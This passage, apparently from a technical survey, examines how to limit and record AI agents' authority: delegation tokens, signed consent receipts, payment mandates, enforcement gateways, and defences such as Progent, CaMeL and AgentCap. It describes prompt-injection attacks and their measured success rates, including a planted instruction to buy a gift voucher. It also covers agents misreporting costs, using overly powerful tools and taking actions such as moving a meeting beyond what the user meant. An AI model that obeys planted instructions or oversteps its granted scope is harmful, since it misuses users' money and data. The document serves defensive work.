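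A restriction can also require proof from someone other than the railway, for instance that the user has confirmed the purchase on their phone. Whoever adds the restriction picks a fresh random key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one that only the confirmation service can open and one that only the railway can open. After the user confirms, the confirmation service uses the key to make a second, short-lived macaroon. The assistant's software must tie the two macaroons together before sending them, or a dishonest recipient could reuse the confirmation elsewhere. The railway then recovers the key and uses it to check the second macaroon. It needs no prior arrangement with the confirmation service.

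All this takes little computation. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC calculation, compared with 458 microseconds for a signature using RSA, then a common digital signature method.

However, macaroons have a serious drawback for a charter because anyone who can check one can also forge one, as with any message authentication code. The railway therefore can't safely let a second company verify its tokens, or use a macaroon to prove to a judge what the user had allowed the agent to do. Madden (2024), a security specialist who likes macaroons, also lists the lack of a standard as a reason to avoid them. They seem best suited to a company that issues and checks its own tokens.

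### Tokens that anyone can check

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the shared secret with digital signatures. The issuer signs a first block of rules with its private key. That block also contains a new public key, and the matching private key accompanies the token. To add a restriction, the holder signs another block with that private key, includes another new public key in it, and passes on the token with only the newest private key. The next holder can add further blocks but can't remove the last one, because that would require the earlier private key, which wasn't passed on.

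Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain, so a user, an auditor and a second railway could all verify the same token.

The restrictions are written in Datalog, a small logic language. The €80 version of the travel grant could contain these checks:

```
check if action("pay_for_ticket");
check if price($p), $p <= 8000;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-11T17:00:00Z;
```

The railway supplies facts about the purchase, such as `price(7500)`, and accepts the token only if every check in every block succeeds. Unlike macaroons, Biscuit gives different services one language for writing restrictions. Prakash considers Biscuit's checks decisively better than macaroons' restrictions, which he regards as too simple for time limits and budgets. That seems unfair, because Birgisson and colleagues let each service choose its own restrictions and use time limits in their examples.

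The drawback is that every service that checks tokens must run a logic engine. Niyikiza's proposal keeps the chain of signatures but replaces the engine with a fixed set of restriction types that a simple program can compare. It uses ordinary JWTs with the structured authorization details from RFC 9396, and binds each token to its holder's key.

In an exchange on the OAuth mailing list in June 2026, Neil Madden pointed out that, unlike with macaroons, the payment helper in Niyikiza's scheme receives the entire chain, including the assistant's wider token, which is still valid. Madden asked what stops an agent further down the chain from using that token. Niyikiza answered that using it requires the assistant's private key, but conceded that a stolen key exposes the token's full authority until the token expires or someone revokes it. He had deliberately left parent tokens valid so that an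 orchestrator could create several child tokens and keep using its own.

Several similar proposals appeared in 2026. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets one app sign a narrower token for another. Asor (2026) intends *Agent Delegation Chain* to converge with Niyikiza's draft, and its September version uses existing OAuth parts and adds no new cryptography. All of these are drafts that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, and Niyikiza's will lapse on 17 December 2026 unless he renews it. The engineers largely agree about the design but haven't settled on a format, so a ticket shop that wants to accept narrowed tokens today has to guess which format will last.

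### Tokens made for agents

A railway may want to know who is using a token, as well as what the token permits. In their proposal for authenticated delegation, South and colleagues argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the necessary permission. They would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth, with a signed credential that links the agent's identity to the user's and lists the agent's permissions and known limitations.

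They illustrate the last item with a doctor's AI assistant that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The assistant can read only text, but the portal treats it as the doctor and opens every record, including a video from a specialist. The assistant produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor misses a standard warning that some information went unused. If the credential had included the limitation, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review. South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for a user's work and private life, so that a service can refuse an assistant that tries to use work documents to fill in a personal form.

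Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol records how authority moved between agents. Its *invocation-bound capability tokens* are either short JWTs, for a single call, or Biscuit chains, for work that several agents share. In Prakash's example, an organisation gives an orchestrator access to any tool, with a budget of $5.00. The orchestrator gives a research agent search and browsing, with a budget of $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary sub-agent only search, with a budget of $0.10. Each handover adds a signed block that must contain a reason. The last agent can add a block with a hash of its result and the cost, which is $0.03 in this example.

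From the completed chain, a user could see who authorized a search and which agents the authority passed through. The chain is weaker evidence of what happened, because the agent that did the work writes and signs the final block and can misreport its costs. The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy, since software can check that the field isn't empty but not that the reason is true.

Prakash tested the protocol on one laptop. A chain with five handovers stayed under 2.5 kilobytes, and checking it took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, delegating and verifying tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of an average run time of 2.75 seconds, so the delay from cryptography is no reason to avoid these tokens.

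The security test is less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack a hundred times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds. The other two, exceeding the protocol's limit on handovers and leaving out the reason, break rules that an ordinary JWT doesn't contain. The test shows that the software follows its specification, but it is little evidence of how well the protocol would resist a determined attacker.

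### AgentCap and its evaluation

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, report the most thorough test of agent tokens among these designs. In their system, the agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine checks it, and if the call passes, the engine signs a token for that purpose alone rather than for the whole task. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

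The token records the agent, the action, the resource, the declared purpose, the session, the expiry time and the number of calls allowed. An agent can pass a token to another agent only if the child token meets five conditions:

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

The child's action a′ and resource r′ must be the same as the parent's. Its budget b′ cannot be larger than the parent's, and its expiry e′ cannot be later. The number of further handovers allowed, d′, must fall with each handover, so a token that starts with a depth of 3 can pass through at most three more agents. The gateway checks these conditions at every link back to the original token.

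The rule is stricter than a macaroon's in that a derived token must keep the same resource. An agent with permission to read all the user's calendars can't derive a token for just one of them and must ask the policy engine for a new token. Budgets here count calls, so limiting the amount of a payment requires a separate rule.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap on two sets of prompt-injection tests. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones in banking, travel, office work and Slack, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked tasks. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.4.

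| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with | Change in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
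| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

These reductions are large, but they come with a noticeable loss of useful work. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o required only a misleading answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used tool-call arguments that the policy left unprotected, or inserted the attacker's values through a field that the policy's author had not marked as untrusted.

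The results don't show how much the tokens contributed, because the researchers did not run the two test collections with parts of the system switched off. AgentCap also checks where sensitive values come from, and rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. This check could stop many of the attacks without any token. There is much less evidence for the child-token rule. In separate small scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

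The researchers also wrote the policies by hand after reading the tests' tool descriptions and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the experiments and wrote no rules against particular attacks, which is fair practice, but a real assistant will get requests that its policy's author never read. Progent, which has a model write the policy for each task, completed 59.64% of attacked AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with AgentCap's 74.88%, each in a single run. Hand-written policies may explain part of that gap.

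### Where narrowing fails

Theft is the most familiar problem. Birgisson and colleagues suggest limiting a bearer token to one network address and a lifetime of a few seconds, so that a stolen copy is soon useless. Binding the token to a key gives stronger protection against theft. Neither measure helps when hostile text tricks the agent that holds the token, because the agent then signs the attacker's request with its own key from its own address. In that case, only a narrow scope limits the damage.

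A token also can't usefully be narrowed beyond what the service can check. If a mail service recognises only "may send mail", an agent can add "only to Alice" to a macaroon, but the service can't check that condition. A well-designed service refuses the token, which makes it useless, though a poorly designed one ignores the condition. The operator then has to put a gateway in front of the mail service to enforce the limit on recipients.

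Services can also interpret the same word differently. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, "write" includes permission to read at some services but not at others. Exchanging a "write" token for a "read" token therefore narrows access at some services but adds a new permission at others. The standard has no general method for deciding which of two requests is broader, and leaves the comparison to each service. It also provides no common way to publish what a type means. According to Zehavi (2026), app developers rely on private agreements for these definitions. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let apps look them up.

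An agent may not narrow a token even when it can. All of these formats accept a child token with nearly the same authority as its parent, so an orchestrator may mistakenly pass on all its authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) takes this decision away from the agent. At each handover, the surrounding software calculates the overlap between the sender's scope and the scope that fits the recipient's role, and grants the recipient only that overlap. This still requires someone to define the roles sensibly.

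Narrowing doesn't protect the user against whoever issues the first token. If the operator's server holds the issuing key, the operator can issue itself a wider token with a valid signature. The user is better protected if the railway or the user's own device holds the key. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, goes further and requires the user's signature before any sub-agent can be created. That would keep a dishonest operator from adding sub-agents in secret, but a user whose assistant creates ten sub-agents an hour would soon sign without checking.

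Narrowing each token does not by itself limit total spending. Suppose the assistant gives each of three helpers a token for at most €80. Each token respects the €200 limit, but if all three helpers spend the full amount, the user pays €240. The macaroon's €200 restriction prevents this only if the railway adds up all purchases under "grant-58", which it can't do if the helpers buy from different railways. Prakash acknowledges that the budgets in his tokens are ceilings for each token and that other software has to enforce the total.

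A better token format wouldn't stop agents from overspending a shared budget. A token can show that an agent had permission to spend money, but not that no other agent has already spent it. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that a scope can be copied safely, because two agents reading the same calendar do no more harm than the user allowed, whereas only one agent can spend the last euro. They prove that agents cut off from each other can't all keep access to the same unspent amount without a risk of overspending.

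Their remedy is to divide the money in advance. If the assistant gives a helper 80 euros, it deducts that amount from its own allowance and has 120 left. *AESP* similarly reserves each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget.

Even this can go wrong when a message gets lost. Zhu and Wang describe a grant for two payments, one each for workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply never arrives, so the controlling software treats A's payment as failed and reassigns its allowance to B, which pays again. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a grant for two. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until the payment service gives reliable proof of what happened. If no proof comes, they treat the allowance as spent. In simulated crashes, delays and repeated messages, their prototype stayed within the budget.

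This safety makes the budget less flexible. If the assistant gets €120 and the helper €80, the helper can't buy a €90 ticket even if the assistant has spent nothing. A shared running total would allow the purchase, but every agent would then have to reach whoever keeps the total before buying anything.

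## Recording what the user agreed to in a form others can verify

A permission token lets a service decide whether to allow an action now. Months later, an auditor, a judge or a bank handling a complaint may need to know what the user agreed to, and the token is often poor evidence of that. A railway can forge its own macaroons, and its signature on a Biscuit token shows only what the railway issued, which may differ from what the user wanted.

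An authorization receipt is a signed record of what the user agreed to, which a third party can verify later. Unlike a token, which should expire quickly, a receipt has to stay readable for as long as a dispute might last. It should also carry the user's signature, not just that of a company whose conduct may be in question. Some designs use one object as both token and receipt. This saves work, but it exposes a record meant for a court to every service that checks a payment.

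### The Delegation Receipt Protocol

Today the user's agreement usually exists only as a chat message, a ticked box or acceptance of the terms of service, and the operator keeps the only account of it. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign a record before the agent does anything:

1. The operator shows the user its instructions to the agent, along with a proposed scope, a list of prohibitions and a time window.
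2. The user reviews them and signs with a private key.
3. The signed receipt goes to an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and a proof that the receipt is in the log.
4. The agent may start only after it has that proof.

The log makes it hard to backdate a receipt once a dispute has begun. A shortened receipt for the train journey might look like this:

```
{
  "scope": { "allowedActions": [
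    { "operation": "read", "resource": "calendar/personal" },
    { "operation": "pay",  "resource": "train_ticket",
      "constraints": { "currency": "EUR", "totalCents": 20000 } }
  ] },
  "boundaries": ["deny:write:*", "deny:delete:*"],
  "timeWindow": { "notBefore": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
                  "notAfter":  "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z" },
  "operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:9c1f...",
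  "modelCommitment": "sha256:47be...",
  "publicKey": { ... },
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The prohibitions under "boundaries" apply no matter what the operator later tells the agent. The scope must consist of structured entries because no program can reliably check a phrase such as "manage email". The €200 limit can go in an optional constraints field. However, the draft's pseudocode for checking the scope compares only the operation, so an implementer who followed it literally would record the limit but never enforce it.

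The hash of the operator's instructions is the protocol's most unusual part. Operators give agents standing instructions that users rarely see and that can change at any time. Before each action, the verifying software hashes the current instructions and refuses to continue if the result differs from the hash in the receipt. Suppose the user signs on Monday, and on Tuesday the operator adds "prefer trains from our partner". The hashes no longer match, and the agent has to stop until the user signs a new receipt. (It also has to stop if the operator corrects a typo.)

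Nelson claims that anyone can use the public log to prove a deviation from these instructions, without further trust assumptions, but this seems too strong. The log can show what the operator committed to on Monday, but the current instructions come from the operator's own server. A dishonest operator could give Monday's text to the verifier and Tuesday's to the model. To address this, Nelson proposes running the agent in a protected area of the processor and having the operating system kernel block anything outside the scope, and acknowledges in the draft that enforcement is incomplete without both. Nelson wrote in April that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party", but weakened this in the June version to "reduces reliance on the operator".

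The model commitment is a hash of the model's name and version, its instructions and settings, and the receipt itself. If the operator switches to another model, the hash should change. The draft's abstract lists this commitment among the things the user signs, but the standard profile makes it optional. The full profile requires it together with special hardware, which the prototype so far only simulates. The definition also seems circular, since the commitment and the receipt's hash are each computed from the other. Implementers will have to exclude one from the other's inputs.

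All this is still one person's proposal. Nelson described it to an IETF mailing list in May, in *Individual Submission* (Nelson, 2026). Version 10 of the draft, dated 13 June, will expire on 15 December 2026 unless Nelson renews it. The alpha prototype passes 1,305 tests, which is evidence that it follows the draft but not that it would withstand a hostile operator.

Even in a finished version, the receipt would contain a public key but no required field showing whose key it is. An operator could therefore generate a key pair, sign a receipt and claim that the user had signed it. Someone outside the operator's control has to vouch that the key belongs to the user.

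### Credentials and payment mandates

A *verifiable credential* can provide that link. It is a signed digital statement that an issuer gives to a person, who keeps it in a wallet app and presents it when needed. For example, a bank might certify that the holder of a certain public key owns a certain card. If the user then signs a permission with the matching private key, the bank's signature on the credential connects the permission to a customer.

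Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to purchases by agents. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed *mandate*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. (Older material such as AP2's *Core Concepts* uses the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.)

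Users who are present approve the finished basket, while those who want the agent to buy something in their absence approve *open* mandates, which contain conditions and the agent's public key. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for one specific purchase. In AP2's sample data, the open mandates allow one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The shop signs the checkout, and the agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the checkout. The shop and the payment companies check that the agent used the right key and that the purchase meets the conditions, then return signed receipts. If the user complains about getting the wrong shoes, the bank can compare what the user allowed, what the agent chose and what the shop offered.

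AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a possible attacker. Only ordinary code on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, may show the mandate to the user and obtain approval. But the shopping agent still writes the mandate's contents, so a manipulated agent can propose bad terms, which the user has to notice before approving.

The trusted surface may also belong to the agent's provider. AP2 allows the user to sign with a key tied to an outside issuer's credential, but it also lets the provider sign with its own key after obtaining consent in its app. The sample mandates use a provider's key. Such a mandate protects a shop against a manipulated agent, but in a dispute between the user and the provider, it shows only that the provider claims the user agreed. Assay's *Mandates*, the documentation of an open-source tool, describes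 a mandate as cryptographic proof that the user authorized the agent, but its diagram shows the app creating and signing the mandate. A charter should require the user's own key wherever the user might have a dispute with the operator.

Checking a signature with the right key doesn't establish what the signed data means. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. Every signature would still be valid if a wallet displayed 20000 as $200 and a payment company interpreted it as $20,000.

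The design may well change. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent for its own standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Verifiable Intent links the user's identity, the user's instructions and the agent's action in one record for disputes, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Card companies don't routinely share what a consumer authorized an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents and asked for feedback.

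### Keys that the agent cannot copy

A signed record is weak evidence that the user agreed if the agent, or malware on the same computer, can sign with the user's key. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes keeping all keys in secure hardware that can sign with them but never releases them. The user's key is an ordinary passkey, the kind people use to log in with a fingerprint. The agent has a separate key for each service, and a background program outside the agent's control determines when to use each one.

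When someone logs in with a passkey, their device signs a challenge from the website. Ganesan replaces the challenge with the hash of a mandate, so the user signs a permission with the same gesture and existing devices need no changes. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry time. Each later request includes the mandate's hash, so the service can connect the request to the permission.

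For an action that needs fresh approval, the program sends a summary to the user's phone. The user then signs a hash of that request, including its single-use challenge and counter, so nobody can reuse the signature for another request. A marker in the request records whether a person approved this action or the agent relied on the general mandate, which could matter a great deal in a dispute. Ganesan has not yet built the full system and reports no measurements of its speed or usability.

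### Proving that a purchase was within a hidden limit

A record detailed enough to settle a dispute can also reveal too much. AP2 reduces this problem with *selective disclosure*. The software that creates the mandate replaces a value with a hash computed from the value and a random string, and signs the hash. The agent keeps the original values and random strings and shows each checker only those it needs. The checker then recalculates the hash to confirm that the value was in the signed mandate. Without the random string, a checker could guess a railway's name, hash the guess and see whether it matches. If the user allows three railways, the agent can show each of them only its own entry. A railway might still count the other hashes, so AP2 lets the wallet add decoy hashes.

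Selective disclosure can't hide a number that the checker has to compare. If the user's limit is €200 and a ticket costs €120, the company that checks the payment must see the €200 limit. In AP2 that company is usually not the merchant, but a merchant may process its own payments. A railway that does so would see the limit and have a good reason to raise the ticket price to just under €200.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In this case, the user's device would first hide the limit L, 20,000 cents, in a *commitment*:

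C = gᴸ · hʳ

Here r is a random number that the device keeps secret, and g and h are fixed public values. The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from a power to its exponent. C therefore reveals nothing useful about L, but the user can't later claim that C contained a different limit. The user signs C instead of the limit.

When the agent wants to buy a ticket at price p, 12,000 cents, anyone can divide C by gᵖ:

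C / gᵖ = gᴸ⁻ᵖ · hʳ

The result is a commitment to what would be left of the limit, here 8,000 cents. The agent must prove that this hidden remainder isn't negative. It commits separately to each of 32 binary digits, proves that each one is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up the remainder. If the ticket cost 21,000 cents, the remainder would be −1,000. In this arithmetic, −1,000 wraps round to a number too large for 32 binary digits, so the agent couldn't produce a valid proof. The railway learns that the price is within the limit and, for any realistic limit, practically nothing else.

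Even with zero-knowledge proofs, a seller can find the user's spending limit by quoting higher and higher prices until a proof fails. Each proof also covers only one purchase, so someone still has to keep the running total. A simpler solution is to let the user's bank check the limit and send the seller only a yes or no. The bank sees the payment anyway, so this seems good enough for ordinary purchases. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when no company in the transaction should know the limit, but they require more computation than a signature.

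### What the signature leaves open

A signature proves only that someone used a particular key, but Nelson treats a valid receipt as proof that the key's holder authorized the receipt's contents at the time recorded in the log. Even if nobody else used the key, the holder may not have understood the contents or foreseen what the agent would do with them.

Suppose the user tells the agent to "sort out my trip to Lyon on Friday". The operator turns this into a receipt that lets the agent write to the calendar and buy train tickets, and the user signs it. The cheapest train leaves during a client meeting, so the agent moves the meeting to the following week, and the calendar notifies the client. Every check passes because the signature is valid, the action is in scope, the time window is open and the operator hasn't changed its instructions. But the user thought "write to the calendar" meant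 adding the train. Nelson acknowledges this gap with a similar example: a user who lets an agent write to a calendar doesn't intend it to delete every event.

The receipt may even leave the user worse off, because an operator that would otherwise have to explain why its agent moved the meeting can point to a signed permission instead. Courts and banks should therefore treat a receipt as evidence of the limits of the agent's authority, not as evidence that the user wanted every action within those limits.

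Readable summaries help somewhat. Nelson would first run the agent on made-up data with no real effects, record what it tries to do, and turn this into a plain-language summary with warnings about payments and deletions. The user would at least learn that the agent writes to the calendar. But a made-up calendar might not contain a clashing meeting, so the test run could miss the action that caused the trouble. The draft also offers a "guided mode" that approves the scope automatically unless the operator requires a manual review, and it doesn't require receipts to record whether anyone reviewed the scope.

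It also does not require them to contain the summary, so if the summary was misleading, the user may have no proof of what was on the screen. AP2's procedure for signing with a wallet is better in this respect, because the data the user signs includes the text for the confirmation screen, which lists the merchant, the items and the total.

Asking the user to confirm the exact action closes most of the gap. If the assistant had asked "Move Friday's client meeting to 18 December?", the user could have refused. The signature would also cover the action itself rather than a broad category that includes it. However, confirmation takes the user's attention and defeats the purpose of an agent that is supposed to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. A malicious operator could also cause approval fatigue on purpose. Nelson would counter this with a minimum interval between requests. Ganesan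 would limit approvals to actions listed in the mandate, but notes that user studies still need to test whether people review such prompts carefully. For now, exact confirmation seems best for rare actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

A separate signing device, such as a phone, protects against malware on the user's computer that misrepresents a request. The malware could display a €79 ticket while requesting a signature for €790, and the user can't tell from a hash which amount it covers. The phone can reveal the difference if it receives the full request, displays it and calculates the hash itself. This fails if the malware has also reached the phone, or if a dishonest operator wrote the phone's approval app. No device can prevent a user from reading a request correctly and still overlooking a risk, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for a trip that might be cancelled.

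## Placing the check where every action must pass it

Tokens and receipts describe what an agent may do, but they can't stop an agent that reaches the payment service without them. Stopping such an agent requires an enforcement point on every route to the tools.

Engineers usually separate the enforcement point from the *decision component*, which receives the facts about a proposed call and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point gathers those facts, sends them to the decision component, and then forwards or drops the call according to the result. The Cedar engine that evaluates the rules for the train journey is a decision component. It does not block calls itself, so the rules have no effect if the surrounding program fails to query the engine or does not act on its result.

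Suppose the enforcement point is a gateway, a server between the assistant and all its tools. On Tuesday the assistant proposes to buy offer 4471 from the railway.

1. The gateway looks up which user and which grant the session belongs to.
2. It asks the railway what offer 4471 is, and learns that it is a train ticket for €75.
3. It sends the decision component the agent's name, the action, the type of item, the time, the currency, the price of 7,500 cents and the 0 cents committed so far.
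4. The decision component finds that Rule 3 permits the purchase and answers allow.
5. The gateway sets €75 of the budget aside, adds the railway credential to the request and sends it. It then passes the ticket back to the assistant.

An hour later, the assistant reads a web page with a planted instruction to buy a €50 gift voucher. It proposes the voucher, offer 9020, but describes it as a "train ticket to Lyon". The price fits the remaining budget and the seller is correct. But the gateway again looks up the item with the railway, and it denies the request because Rule 3 covers only train tickets. It sends no order and returns a short reason to the assistant, which can go back to its task. If the gateway had relied on the assistant's description, it would have approved the voucher.

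The item could also change between the check and the purchase. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the target of an operation before deciding whether to allow it, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same target. For a ticket, the gateway can include the checked price in the order, so that the railway rejects the order if the price has risen.

### Six places for the check

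| Place | What a check there can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The whole conversation | Any call the model makes despite the instruction |
| The agent framework | Each tool call that the framework starts | Programs that reach the network by another route |
| A wrapper around a tool | That tool's arguments | Other tools that reach the same service |
| A gateway | Calls from every agent connected to it | Tools built into the agent |
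| The operating system or network | Files, processes and network addresses, whatever program uses them | The meaning of a request, such as the price in an encrypted order |
| The service | Every request for its own resources | The user's task and limits, unless the request includes them; purchases elsewhere |

A limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and models often use more power than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

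An agent framework, the program that runs the loop between a model and its tools, can inspect each call before it runs, but common frameworks leave that to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit and found that, by default, all three control which tools the model can use but don't authorize each call based on its actual arguments. Unless the developer adds a check, an agent with the payment tool can pay any amount to anyone the tool can reach.

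Developers can often add the check through a hook, a point where the framework runs code from outside itself. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String*, uses a hook in Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. The hook runs before each tool call, so CapScope can cancel the call and send the model the reason. But one of Pi's built-in tools runs command lines, and a single command can start a program that takes many actions without triggering the hook. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that the stop controls in widely used agent frameworks did not block every effect.

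A gateway runs outside the agent's process, so hostile code inside the agent can't simply switch it off. The agent might still bypass the gateway, but the operating system or network can prevent this with a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. The firewall can't distinguish a €75 order from a €750 one, so the gateway needs to check the price.

Only the service receives every request for its own resources, whatever route the request takes. Under OAuth, the service also makes the actual authorization decision, as Ibrahim and Li point out. A railway's service, for example, can check exactly what it is selling and for how much, but not whether the user wants to travel on Friday or whether another railway has already sold them a ticket.

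For the train journey, the best arrangement seems to be a firewall that forces all traffic through the gateway, a gateway that applies the user's rules, and a spending limit at the railway or the bank in case the first two fail. Agents that operate websites by clicking need an additional check, because a click on "Pay" isn't a tool call with a price in it. Zhou and Zhang mention ceLLMate, which intercepts the browser's requests.

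### Why the gateway should hold the credentials

A gateway is easy to bypass if the agent has the user's railway credential. The agent, or anyone who tricks it, can send the credential straight to the railway, which has no reason to refuse it. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that never enters its context, however cleverly it reasons.

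*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which derives permissions from an agent's plan, checks every call the agent makes. The agent receives only a session token, which the mail service and calendar do not accept, and attaches it to each call. MiniScope looks up the permissions for that session, checks the call and, if it passes, replaces the token with the user's real credential. Without this step, a malicious agent could submit a harmless plan, collect the credential and then carry out a different plan.

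Some systems go further and don't let the agent execute the operation. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang include in their survey, the user approves a standardized description of an operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation.

Moving credentials to a gateway also concentrates them. A thief who breaks into the gateway may get everyone's mail, calendars and payment accounts, instead of the one user's calendar that a single agent might expose. The move still seems worthwhile, because a gateway is ordinary software that engineers can test and that never takes instructions from a web page. Storing narrow, short-lived tokens in the gateway instead of master passwords reduces the damage from a break-in.

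### Five systems and their results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the name and arguments of each tool call and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending the user a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model that writes Progent's policies proposes allowing three more tools. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions falls within another, finds that the new policy would allow more than the old one, so the change needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the next update restricts messages to that name. Progent applies this update automatically because it only removes permissions.

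One of the recent emails then contains an instruction for the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy-writing model might act on this and propose adding the mail tool, but the solver would flag the addition and the approver could refuse it.

Progent cut the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another test collection, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's warnings had no effect and the improvement came from the model writing sensible policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the review might not be too tiring.

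It is less clear how much Progent reduces an agent's usefulness. Shi and colleagues report that it preserved usefulness, but in the AgentCap evaluation with the same model, an agent using Progent completed noticeably fewer AgentDojo tasks under attack than an undefended agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand.

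CaMeL prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted material. If the user asks for "the train that Anna recommends in her last email", the first model writes the steps: find the email, extract the train number, look up the price, buy the ticket. A planted instruction in the email can't add a step, because the program already exists.

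The email can still supply a false value, such as the wrong train number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments and their labels against a policy. The policy could, for instance, block sending a document to an address that came from a web page.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. CaMeL's separation also seems awkward for tasks like Alice's to-do list, where the user wants an email to determine the next steps.

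MiniScope is coarser than either, because it grants whole OAuth scopes and asks the user before adding one. The user can allow it once, for the session or always. Zhu and colleagues built test requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and found that MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The evaluation covered permissions, delay and effort, but didn't measure what share of attacks MiniScope would stop. MiniScope can't stop attacks within a scope the user has already granted, such as a message to the wrong person.

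The same calculation revealed excessive permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions that covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough for its tools. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the user's data instead of to tools. It arranges resources in trees, so permission to read a year of the calendar includes every month in it. Each application supplies a function that translates a call into the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. The same permissions apply when the agent uses a website, where AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent may not see.

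In their flight-booking demonstration, the agent could read the calendar for June 2026 but not for July, and it couldn't add an event in June. It could search for flights but needed separate permission to book a particular one, and AC4A then blocked it from reading the credit card. Sharma and Grossman chose these requests to show the boundaries, and they report no attack rates or delays. AC4A also can't easily express "checkout under 200 dollars", so the travel grant's central rule would need an awkward workaround. Because AC4A's permissions last until someone removes them, an agent with permission to edit one event could later delete another on the same day.

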